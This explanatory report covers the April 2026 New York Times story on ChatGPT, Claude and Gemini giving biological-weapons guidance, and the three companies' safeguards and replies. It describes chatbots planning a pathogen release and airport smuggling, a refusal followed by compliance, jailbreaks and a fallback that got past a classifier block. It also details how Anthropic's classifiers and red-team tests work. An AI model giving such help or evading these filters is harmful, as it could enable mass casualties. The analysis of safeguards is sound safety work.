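# How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google responded to the April 2026 New York Times report on chatbots and biological weapons

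## What The New York Times reported on 29 April 2026

On 29 April 2026 The New York Times reported that scientists had obtained detailed guidance on biological weapons from OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, by Gabriel J.X. Dance, drew on more than a dozen conversations that scientists had shared with the newspaper. The chatbots' answers covered how to buy genetic material, turn it into a weapon and release it in public places, and some covered how to avoid detection. The companies' replies depend on who held each conversation, which product they used, and whether it was available to the public at the time.

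Chatbots learn from enormous collections of text, including a good deal of published biology. Much of that biology is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both legitimate research and harm. For example, Brian Hie, a computational biologist at Stanford University, told the Times that the latest version of Evo, an AI model for biological design, can design proteins to fight cancer but could also invent new toxins. Developers therefore train chatbots to refuse some biology questions, and they have to decide which ones.

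Dance reports that most experts still think a major biological attack improbable. The full text, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, puts the number of biological attacks since 1970 at a few dozen, most of them fairly small. But dozens of experts told the Times that AI, along with other recent changes, had raised the risk by increasing the number of people who could cause harm. Laboratory protocols once found in journals are now spread across the internet. Companies sell synthetic DNA and RNA directly to consumers, and a scientist can divide a sensitive job among several private laboratories. A chatbot can help to manage all of this. Dance also reports that the Trump administration had relaxed oversight of AI and that federal budget requests for biodefence had fallen by nearly half in a year, although a White House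 official said the administration remained committed to keeping Americans safe.

The article discloses that The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI denies the claims. The newspaper does not appear to have corrected the article. The Star's reprint carried no correction in June 2026, nor did an extract on the MIT Media Lab's website in July.

### The unreleased chatbot that David Relman tested

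AI companies look for dangerous behaviour in their products partly by red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse. For biology, the companies often bring in outsiders. A developer might pay a virologist to spend a few evenings trying to get forbidden laboratory advice out of a new model.

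David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the federal government on biological threats, was hired by an AI company to test a chatbot before its release, and did the work in the summer of 2025. Relman told the Times that one evening the chatbot explained how to modify a well-known pathogen to resist known treatments. It then identified a security lapse in a large public transit system and laid out a plan for releasing the pathogen there to maximize casualties and minimize the chance of arrest. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said. At his request, the newspaper withheld the name of the pathogen and other specifics.

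This exchange is the most alarming in the article and the hardest to use as evidence about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Relman, citing a confidentiality agreement, would not name the product, which may have come from any of the three companies or from a fourth. The product was not available to the public at the time. Companies red-team models to find such answers before customers do. The company added some safeguards afterwards, though Relman thought them insufficient. Nobody has said publicly how the released version would have answered.

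Retellings of the story tended to lose this distinction. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), a same-day summary on a San Francisco news site, presented Relman's story as one of several about "chatbots on the market". The OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons*, an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, makes the reverse error. Its AI-generated summary attributes all the findings to experts whom AI companies had hired.

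### The conversations with public chatbots

The rest of the article concerns products already open to the public. Most of the examples came from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who has warned for years about the misuse of synthetic biology. Dance calls him "something of a Cassandra" in his field. Esvelt regularly questions the leading chatbots, sometimes in an assumed role and often as a version of himself, a scientist interested in virology. He considered some of what he obtained too dangerous to share. He has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI, but the article does not connect these conversations with paid work.

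Esvelt asked ChatGPT about dropping substances from high altitude and got an explanation of how a weather balloon could spread biological material over an American city. ChatGPT first gave repeated warnings, then refused to help model the spread of biological material on the grounds that the information was "too easy to repurpose for harm". Later in the conversation it did so anyway, modelling how pollen grains would drift over a large western city. The calculation is an example of dual-use knowledge, since a researcher who studies allergies might want the same one.

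A refusal followed by compliance, like this one, is hard to score. Researchers who compare chatbots usually report a refusal rate, the share of a set of prompts that a model declines to answer. Esvelt's exchange would count as a refusal if they scored only the first answer, but as a failure to refuse if they scored the whole exchange.

Gemini ranked pathogens for him by the damage they could do to the cattle or pork industries. For cattle, it listed five, estimated the economic loss from each, and described one of the threats as "historically catastrophic". In a separate conversation, it gave advice on getting a biological weapon through airport security. Companies cannot simply block the whole subject of livestock disease, because vets, farmers and insurers have good reasons to ask which diseases would cost the most. Refusing them would be over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request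 because it resembles a harmful one.

Claude produced a recipe for a new toxin, adapted from a cancer drug, that would sterilise rodents. The recipe's relevance to weapons depends on adapting the toxin to people, which Claude did not do in the exchange as Dance describes it. Esvelt said that a biologist could do so fairly easily. Anthropic disputed the significance of the example.

The remaining conversation came from a scientist in the Midwest, who asked the Times for anonymity because he feared professional reprisal. He asked Deep Research, a Google tool that produces long written reports, for a protocol for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic. The answer was 8,000 words long and covered acquiring the genetic pieces and putting them together. The scientist said it contained errors, but he believed it could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions.

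The article outlines about five of the dozen or more conversations. It gives no version number for any of the chatbots. This matters because companies replace their models every few months, and the companies' replies rely on differences between old and new ones. To check the transcripts, the Times showed them to seven experts in virology and biosecurity who had no part in producing them. The seven apparently included Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons specialist who once worked in one of the most secure laboratories in the United States. Both took at least some of the conversations seriously.

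### The newspaper's own tests

The Times also questioned two of the chatbots itself. A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to answer questions its safeguards are meant to block. A crude one might present a forbidden question as part of a game. The Times used what it called a standard jailbreak approach on ChatGPT, which then discussed details of a lethal virus. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, compared the models' safeguards in general to "a flimsy wooden fence".

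The Times needed no jailbreak in its test of Claude. Esvelt had said that Anthropic adjusted Claude's filters so that it would no longer discuss a certain microbe that attacks crops. Such filters commonly rely on a classifier, a separate program that reads prompts or answers and flags or blocks the dangerous ones. When the Times asked about the microbe, Claude declined, and the newspaper received a suggestion to continue the conversation with an earlier version of the model. Passing a blocked conversation to another model, usually an older or less capable one, is called a fallback. The earlier version then described in detail the conditions in which the microbe would destroy thousands of acres of an important crop. Anthropic told the Times that it had deliberately designed the fallback this way.

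These two tests are a small sample, and the newspaper does not say in the article how many other attempts it made or how many failed. They do show that a journalist without a biologist's training or a contract with the developer could get past a refusal on a public product in early 2026. The Claude result also involved an arrangement that Anthropic had chosen, so an unnoticed lapse cannot explain it.

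### The White House demonstration of 2023

The virus in the ChatGPT test was also the subject of a demonstration that Esvelt helped stage for White House officials in April 2023. Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a box into the Eisenhower Executive Office Building. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), it held a dozen test tubes with the ingredients of a potential pandemic, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. The demonstration did much to bring chatbots and biological weapons to Washington's attention.

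Published accounts differ on which chatbot was used. Dance writes that Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help assembling a deadly pathogen, received accurate instructions and a list of raw materials, and packed the unassembled pieces in a box for a colleague to take to the meeting. In Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* (2024), a podcast with the reporter Riley Griffin, the chatbot is Claude. Anthropic had hired Casagrande to test it, and he and a team that included virologists and microbiologists spent more than 150 hours questioning it while posing as bioterrorists. They found it good at brainstorming, and it also advised on where to buy materials with less scrutiny. The blog post *Biological weapons from AI?* by Chemjobber (2024) quotes another passage from Bloomberg's article, in which Casagrande turned to Esvelt to buy the synthetic DNA for a pathogen that Claude had suggested. Esvelt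 may also have consulted ChatGPT, which would reconcile the two versions, but neither mentions a second chatbot, so the demonstration is poor evidence against any one company.

It is also debatable how much this proved, since the DNA in the tubes was not infectious without skilled laboratory work. Chemjobber, the pen name of a chemist who writes about the profession, thought that Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak, and that university libraries were more likely than ChatGPT to help a would-be attacker. The officials were more impressed, and Griffin traces a large government effort on biological risk back to these early briefings. An Anthropic founder told her that the company had made changes to address the weaknesses that Casagrande's team found. Meanwhile, Esvelt was studying the question in the classroom. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*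 (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), of which he was the senior author, describes an MIT course that had students without scientific training investigate what chatbots could be prompted to reveal.

### The measure in dispute

Sceptics in the Times article make the same objection as Chemjobber, that libraries hold the same information, and add that making a deadly virus takes years of laboratory practice. They are denying that chatbots provide uplift, which is how much more a person can do towards a harmful goal with the AI than with the internet and other ordinary sources. Bengio and colleagues explain that uplift can be measured by comparing people who attempt a task with the AI against people who have only a baseline such as internet access. If 12 out of 20 students with a chatbot completed a laboratory exercise and 10 out of 20 with a search engine did, the uplift would be two students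 in 20. A frightening transcript does not measure uplift, because it doesn't show what people could do without the chatbot.

The one criminal case that Dance cites is from August 2025, when police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a 35-year-old physician. They accused him of plotting an attack for the Islamic State group and of trying to extract a lethal toxin from plant material. A lead investigator told the Times that the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and from AI-powered Google searches. The OECD monitor's automated text gives this arrest as a reason to class the whole story as an "incident", its label for harm that has occurred, rather than a "hazard". But the case shows only that a suspect consulted a chatbot. Like the transcripts, it does not establish whether a chatbot gave someone information they could not have found elsewhere.

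OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disputed that the conversations had given anyone enough to cause harm.

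## The biological safeguards in place from May 2025 to April 2026

When the article appeared, each company had a written policy that required stronger safeguards once a model reached a specified level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. These policies were Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's Frontier Safety Framework. All three treated biological weapons as a major danger, but each company chose its own threshold and judged for itself whether a model had reached it.

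The companies want their chatbots to refuse a person with no scientific training who asks for a complete laboratory protocol for making a virus that once caused a pandemic, much like the protocol that the Midwestern scientist obtained from Google's Deep Research. They also want the chatbots to answer a nurse who asks which disinfectants destroy viruses on door handles. A filter that looked only for alarming words might stop both requests, because both are about viruses.

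### Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025 every Claude model ran under ASL-2, a baseline that includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds stronger measures against misuse by customers and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's filters. Anthropic's policy requires ASL-3 for a model that could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

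Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model under ASL-3, although Anthropic had not established that it crossed the threshold requiring those safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold for ASL-2 to be sufficient, but had improved on tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic therefore decided to have the stronger safeguards ready for its next leading model, whether or not they proved necessary. Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the tests, and some outside red-teamers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried.

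Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* states that a model must have the higher standard unless the company has determined that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic kept the option of removing the safeguards if later tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

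In one experiment, Claude Opus 4 scored close to Anthropic's threshold for ASL-3. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the trial, in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the internet group scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points. The ratio is 2.53, below the ASL-3 threshold of 2.8. But the top of that range, 76%, would give a ratio of about 3, so the trial could not firmly establish whether Opus 4 was above or below the threshold. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 gave a ratio of 1.70, and Anthropic released it under ASL-2. Every participant's plan contained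 critical failures, even with Opus 4.

Anthropic designed the ASL-3 safeguards against attackers without expertise. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company assumed that such a person would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon, so a jailbreak that works once would be of little use. Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, and especially on those that do not reduce the quality of the answers. According to the report, the safeguards do not aim to defend against other jailbreaks or to withhold single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent.

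This assumption matters for the Times article, which describes individual conversations rather than months of coaching. Anthropic's classifiers also aim to block brief requests for dangerous help, but the company admitted that it was less sure of its protection if a novice could quickly get a useful plan and then carry it out alone. Anthropic also gave priority to agents that could cause a pandemic. The Claude examples in the article, a toxin for rodents and a microbe that attacks crops, fall outside that priority. An answer about either could get through even if the safeguards were serving their main purpose, though Esvelt's account of the crop microbe suggests that the filters covered more than pandemic agents.

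### How Anthropic's classifiers screen a conversation

The main addition under ASL-3 was a set of classifiers that monitor conversations in real time. Anthropic first wrote what it calls a constitution, which divides uses of Claude into those that are prohibited, those that are clearly permissible, and those that could be legitimate but are relevant to the weapons in question. It used this document to generate artificial conversations of each kind, then trained the classifiers, which are themselves language models, to block the harmful conversations and allow the permitted ones. At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

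*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, describes the first generation of classifiers. One classifier reads the user's prompt. Another reads Claude's answer as Claude writes it and can stop the answer midway.

The prompt classifier would check the request for the virus protocol first. If the user had disguised the request well enough to pass, it would reach Claude, which Anthropic has trained to refuse such requests. If Claude answered anyway, the second classifier would check the protocol as Claude wrote it and should stop the answer. The user therefore needs wording that gets past all three safeguards and still produces an answer good enough to follow. The nurse's question goes through the same checks, which the nurse won't notice if they work properly.

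According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation of these classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 harmless requests.

Anthropic also ran a public challenge that invited people to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four did so on all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. But Anthropic warned that the classifiers on its public models might be easier to beat, because they were smaller than those in the challenge and were meant to raise fewer false alarms.

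Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic tested the classifiers it planned to use. They blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 examples made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked every prompt and answer in a set from one of Anthropic's own trials on planning an attack. They blocked less on two outside tests of biological knowledge: 64.6% of WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, and 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that arise in virology laboratories. Anthropic had not expected to block all of either, because both tests leave out the most dangerous material. But with more than a quarter of the virology questions getting through, a scientist such as Esvelt could have a long and detailed conversation about dual-use virology without triggering a classifier.

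### The second generation of classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) described a redesign of the classifiers. The old ones judged prompts and answers separately, so they could miss an answer that looked harmless without its question. The researchers, all at Anthropic, replaced the prompt classifier with one that follows the whole exchange. This made jailbreaks harder to find but increased the computation the safeguards needed by about half, so the team looked for a way to do most of the screening with less.

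The cheap part of the final design is a linear probe, a small formula that works on numbers Claude has already computed. For each token (a word or part of a word), Claude produces internal values called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

Here ψ stands for the activations at that token, W for the weights, b for a constant, and σ for a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers averaged the scores over a run of neighbouring tokens before converting them to probabilities, so that one odd word could not cause a whole conversation to be flagged.

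The probe screens all traffic and passes the exchanges it flags to a second stage, which uses more computing power and combines a probe with a separate language model. Only the second stage can block an answer, so a false alarm in the first uses a little extra computing time but doesn't cause a refusal. This allowed the team to make the first stage very sensitive. In an earlier version that used a small language model in place of the probe, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The nurse's question might well be in that 10%, and the second stage should then let it through.

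Cunningham and colleagues tested the finished system on real traffic in what they call a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system records its results without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Anthropic estimated that the system added about 1% to the computing required.

This false-alarm rate is an average over everything people ask Claude, most of which has nothing to do with biology, so biologists probably saw a higher rate. In 2025, when Anthropic retrained an experimental classifier to resist new jailbreaks, false alarms on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company thought more examples of harmless advanced biology would fix this.

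The researchers compared the designs by paying people to attack them and try to get answers to eight questions about CBRN weapons. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
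| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The later designs look better than the first, but there is little evidence that the final version improves on the one without a probe. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final version, and at the earlier version's rate they would have found one or two. Cunningham and colleagues also report in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks in the version without a probe, using automated tools and substantial effort. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak in the final version by the time the paper appeared, after more than 1,700 hours of attempts.

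Anthropic was less specific about which design protected its public models. In its *Risk Report* a month later, it wrote that it had repeatedly changed the classifiers to make them more robust and cheaper, and that it generally ran a dedicated bug bounty before a significant change.

### Which Claude models had the classifiers

According to Anthropic, the classifiers covered only the Claude Opus 4 family in early September 2025. The company extended ASL-3 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that month, and by February 2026 it had done the same for its larger models Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5, a fast and cheap model released in October 2025, ran under ASL-2, as did Sonnet 4 and older models.

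Claude Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026, the month of the Times article. By then Anthropic had rewritten its policy, which now uses the term "CB-1" for the danger that a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says the classifiers on Opus 4.7 are at least as strong as its earlier ASL-3 protections. The same summary says Anthropic's tests suggested that the model could save even experts substantial time and could connect information across fields in ways relevant to catastrophic biological weapons.

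Haiku 4.5 has no classifier of this kind to stop the person who wants the virus protocol. The main obstacle would be the model's training to refuse, though Anthropic also monitors all its models for signs of misuse. A conversation that falls back from a newer Claude model to an older one could therefore move from ASL-3 to ASL-2 safeguards, depending on the older model.

Anthropic defends this arrangement by arguing that the ASL-2 models are too weak to add much risk, even when someone has full access to them. The test results in its *Risk Report* give this some support. On one set of virology tasks, Sonnet 4 scored 0.635, below the ASL-3 mark of 0.8, while Opus 4.6 scored 0.912. But the best ASL-2 model scored 39.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where human experts averaged 22.1%, so a model that is weak by Anthropic's standards can still know more virology than most people who might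 misuse it. Anthropic reports that all its models beat the experts on this test, and it uses the test only to follow the trend.

Training a model to refuse also has weaknesses that vary between releases. Anthropic's policy experts read long test conversations with Opus 4.7 and found that it was good at noticing when a user was gradually working towards something harmful. But according to Anthropic, it also accepted harmless or professional explanations more readily than Opus 4.6 had, and was more willing to go into detail because of them. Anthropic's examples concern romance scams and violent extremism, but the finding is relevant to Esvelt, who often questioned chatbots as a scientist with an interest in virology. A chatbot has to identify legitimate scientists almost entirely from what they type.

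### Anthropic's other layers

Biologists who need answers that the classifiers block can apply for an exemption. Anthropic vets applicants by hand, looking at whether their organisation is legitimate, how it protects its information and whether it has followed the usage policy. In November 2025 Anthropic began to grant exemptions to individual employees of large organisations instead of to everyone who worked there. By February 2026 one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had them. Anthropic also offered Claude without classifiers to American officials with security clearances, on isolated government networks.

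The remaining measures are meant to find jailbreaks and repair the damage. Anthropic pays outsiders to report jailbreaks. The top reward rose from $26,000 in May 2025 to $45,000 by February 2026, and more than 100 people took part in a typical month. Contractors also search criminal forums for jailbreaks and stolen passwords. Anthropic wrote that since May 2025 it had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak.

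Two of these measures did not go as planned. In 2025 Anthropic had described offline monitoring, in which slower, more powerful classifiers review conversations afterwards, as an important backstop. By February 2026 it had "de-emphasized" this monitoring because the results were not actionable enough to prioritise. Anthropic had also expected to fix many jailbreaks within one to ten days, but it later said that the ones it found privately had taken longer to fix than it had hoped and that it was still working on the latest.

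### OpenAI's "High" rating

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches "High" capability in biology if it could give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help that enables them to create biological or chemical threats. This threshold is close to Anthropic's. OpenAI will not release a model rated High until it is confident that it has sufficiently reduced the risk. In June 2025, OpenAI predicted in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its next models would reach this level. The company had already put early versions of its safeguards on models below the threshold, such as o3.

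ChatGPT Agent, the first model rated High, arrived a month later. It could browse websites, run code and carry out research in many steps. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT agent system card* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, but had taken a precautionary approach. Anthropic had reasoned in much the same way about Opus 4 two months earlier. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in the blog post *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, confirmed that no earlier model had been rated High for biology.

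OpenAI kept the High classification for later models. It treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, as High, with the same caveat about evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), from March, describes the company's overall approach to safety as similar to that for earlier models in the series. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, which followed in April, was also High in biology and chemistry. ChatGPT's leading models had therefore been under the High safeguards for about nine months when the Times published its article.

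### How OpenAI's layers work

Soon after ChatGPT Agent launched, Nikki Teran, a consultant to the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explained in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* that OpenAI sorts biological content into red, yellow and green categories. Red content is direct help with biological weapons that has no legitimate purpose. Yellow content could be dangerous but also has scientific uses. Green content is basic science that poses little risk.

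The request for the virus protocol comes from a novice who wants step-by-step instructions, and OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests. If the model starts to comply, automated monitors that watch for suspicious biological activity should block the answer. A block also triggers an automated review, and OpenAI's staff step in when necessary. They can suspend the account, investigate the user further and, in egregious cases, tell the police. The nurse's question about disinfectants is green, so ChatGPT should answer it.

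Yellow requests, such as a virologist asking why an experiment keeps failing, are the hardest to handle. OpenAI regards detailed instructions and laboratory troubleshooting as risky in the wrong hands, so it trains its models to give the general public "high-level insights" without enough detail for a novice to misuse. In theory, an expert can fill in the gaps, but the virologist still gets a vaguer answer than a colleague would give. OpenAI acknowledged that its default would err on the side of caution. It also trained all the GPT-5 models with safe-completions, a newer method that teaches a model to look for a safe answer where it might once have refused outright.

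Esvelt's conversation about the weather balloon shows why the category is difficult to screen. A safeguard that checked only the latest message, a question about drifting pollen, would probably not block it.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI expected that an attacker would need weeks or months of help. According to Teran, it therefore concentrated on detecting prolonged misuse and on the steps where help from AI would be most dangerous, rather than trying to block every question that might be risky. Account enforcement suits this approach because someone who keeps returning to the same forbidden subject gives reviewers much more evidence than a single conversation would.

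In June 2025 OpenAI was also developing rules for giving approved institutions access to what it called maximally helpful models, for biological work such as diagnostics and treatments. Teran, whose view of OpenAI's safeguards was generally favourable, asked how the company would vet researchers under this "trusted access program", how well the traffic-light system would resist jailbreaks, and how quickly OpenAI would notice a malicious user.

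### Google's critical level and alert threshold

Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets a critical capability level for each serious danger, the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if Google did nothing to reduce it. The framework also sets a lower alert threshold, at which a model may be getting close to the critical level. Google uses this threshold because tests are infrequent and imprecise, and it wants to notice a dangerous model before the model crosses the critical level.

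Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, but neither it nor Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the critical level, according to a summary of Google's reports by Marshall and colleagues, most of whom work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Google applied mitigations to both models as a precaution. Marshall and colleagues do not list them, but note that AI developers generally rely on safety training and on filters for prompts and answers.

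If Google used the same kinds of layers, the request for the virus protocol would have to get past a filter on the prompt, Gemini's own training and a filter on the answer. The nurse's question should pass all three. Deep Research answered the Midwestern scientist's request for a protocol, so either no layer classified the request as dangerous or none was set to stop it.

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were treating their leading models as capable of significantly helping a novice, and Google was not. Gemini may have been less capable in biology, or Google may have set a higher bar, used different tests or required firmer evidence. The ratings alone are not enough to tell which, because each company measured its own models against its own definition. Google's rating depended on a judgement about what Gemini could do, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI no longer relied on their best models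 being too limited to help a novice significantly, and so needed their safeguards to work.

### What outsiders could check

Of the three companies, Anthropic published the most information about its safeguards. It reported the number of attempts in its tests, the number that succeeded, the cost of the classifiers and which models had them. It also disclosed unflattering facts, such as the slow repairs and the decline of offline monitoring, which makes the rest somewhat easier to believe. But Anthropic ran or paid for most of these tests. It did not publish the details of its threat models, and it redacted parts of its 2025 safeguards report and its *Risk Report*, including one whole section on safeguards. People who join its bug bounty must sign a confidentiality agreement.

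OpenAI explained its layers of safeguards clearly in June 2025 but did not say how often the monitors caught dangerous answers or how many accounts it had suspended. It withheld details that might help someone get around the safeguards. Teran praised the ChatGPT Agent system card as detailed and pointed to the extensive outside red-teaming behind it. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent* was more critical, calling OpenAI's standard for protecting its models from theft so vague that a claim to have met it was "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

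OpenAI and Anthropic both worked with the American and British government institutes that test AI models. Anthropic also consulted Deloitte and SecureBio on how an attacker might use Claude, and both helped develop its tests. OpenAI paired biologists with people skilled at breaking safeguards, because few experts in one field know the other. The companies decided which outsiders to invite and, for the most part, what to publish.

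Anyone else could test the public chatbots by asking them questions, as Esvelt and the Times did. Such a test can show whether a model refuses or a classifier blocks the answer, but it shows very little about the safeguards that act later. If an OpenAI reviewer had read one of the conversations the next morning and decided that the user was a harmless scientist, Esvelt and the Times might not have known.

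## What the three companies said in reply, 29 April to early May 2026

The companies' known replies come from two articles. The Times printed comments from all three on 29 April 2026, and Inc., an American business magazine, later obtained longer statements from Google and Anthropic. Sarkari Forms' *‘Deviousness and cunning’* is an undated repost of Inc.'s article. Neither the Times nor Inc. named the people who spoke for Google and OpenAI. Alexandra Sanderford, whom the Times called a safety leader at Anthropic, spoke to the newspaper for the company, and an unnamed spokesperson gave its statement to Inc. None of the companies appears to have published its own point-by-point reply.

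According to the full text of the Times report published in The Star, all three companies said that the chats shared with the Times did not provide enough detail to allow someone to cause harm. They also said that they were constantly improving their systems to balance potential risks and benefits. The Times paraphrased these comments, so each company may have worded the claim about harm somewhat differently.

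The claim covers the conversations that scientists gave to the newspaper. It does not obviously cover the two tests that the Times ran itself, or anything that Esvelt withheld. We also learn nothing from it about Relman's conversation, because the public doesn't know which company made that chatbot. The Times did not report how much of each transcript the companies saw before they answered.

"Enough detail to allow someone to cause harm" is also a demanding standard. An answer that leaves out one essential step does not meet it, but might still save a good deal of work for a biologist who can supply that step, and a measurement of uplift would include the work saved. The companies' comments on individual examples are therefore more informative than the joint denial, although several of those comments do not address harm at all.

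| Example | Product | What the company said about it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of livestock diseases; advice on airport security | Gemini | The information was public and not harmful |
| Protocol for a virus that once caused a pandemic | Google's Deep Research | The newest models would no longer answer |
| Toxin to sterilise rodents | Claude | Plausible text is very different from what someone would need to act |
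| Crop microbe, described after a fallback | Claude | Older models are less likely to give harmful information |
| Weather balloon and drifting pollen | ChatGPT | The example did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm |
| Lethal virus, discussed after a jailbreak | ChatGPT | OpenAI regularly monitors for jailbreaks |
| Suspect arrested in India | ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches | OpenAI: he sought information already online. Google: not enough information to comment |

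### Google

A Google spokesperson told the Times that the company's biology experts had determined that the information in the chats was publicly available and not harmful. This comment seems to address Esvelt's conversations with Gemini about livestock diseases and airport security, because it directly follows those two examples in the text that The Star reprinted and refers to chats with an earlier Gemini model. Google also told Inc. that the outputs "lack actionable specificity that could lead to misuse".

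Google argued that the information in the answers was public and that it was not specific. These are separate claims. The methods section of a virology paper is public, but a trained person may be able to follow it, while a chatbot's vague suggestion might appear nowhere else and still be useless. Google would have a strong defence if both claims were true of each answer. The ranking of livestock diseases fits the argument fairly well, since estimates of what outbreaks cost farmers are easy to find. The advice on getting a weapon through airport security is harder to judge because the Times published none of it.

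Google did not say who its biologists were, how many of them had read the chats, or how they had checked that the information was public. They may have found each fact online, or searched for a source that put the facts together as Gemini had. The difference matters because the Times described Esvelt's transcripts as combining scientific rigour with strategic reasoning, and a ranking can be unpublished even if every entry in it is public.

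In Google's reply about Deep Research, the spokesperson said that the company's newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" inquiries, including the request for the virus protocol. The Times did not report any finding by Google's biologists about the 8,000-word protocol in particular. The statement that Sarkari Forms reproduces refers to "the responses provided", which might include the protocol or mean only the Gemini chats.

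Google counted the request among the more serious ones and had its newest models refuse it, which is a little odd if its experts did judge the protocol harmless. A company might refuse all such requests as a precaution, even if one particular answer had too many mistakes to be dangerous, and the Midwestern scientist himself said that this one contained errors. But Google did not give that explanation or respond to his view that the protocol could have significantly helped someone with bad intentions.

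### Anthropic

Sanderford's main comment was about the rodent toxin, which Esvelt had said a biologist could adapt to people relatively easily. She disagreed, telling the Times that a chatbot can write something that sounds plausible without "giving someone what they'd need to act", and that the gap between the two is enormous. Wilkins's article on the technology site Futurism, *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack*, gives her title as head of trust, safety policy and enforcement.

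The distinction is sound. Chatbots can write recipes that look right to a reader who could neither carry them out nor spot the mistakes, and anyone who wanted to use the toxin would still have to make and test it. But Sanderford's comment does not establish that this recipe was merely plausible. Anthropic could have said that the recipe contained a serious error, that the toxin would not have worked in rodents, or that adapting it to people was much harder than Esvelt thought, but the Times reported no such explanation. The company had a reason to be vague, because pointing out an error might help someone correct it. Still, readers have no way to choose between Esvelt's assessment and Anthropic's.

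Sanderford also acknowledged that AI posed risks. She said Anthropic had set strict thresholds for refusing biological prompts, accepting "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution". But Claude did supply the toxin recipe. Strict thresholds don't help if neither the model nor its filters identify a request as dangerous, or if the user is talking to a version without them. Anthropic did not say which of these had happened, or whether it would want Claude to refuse the same request now.

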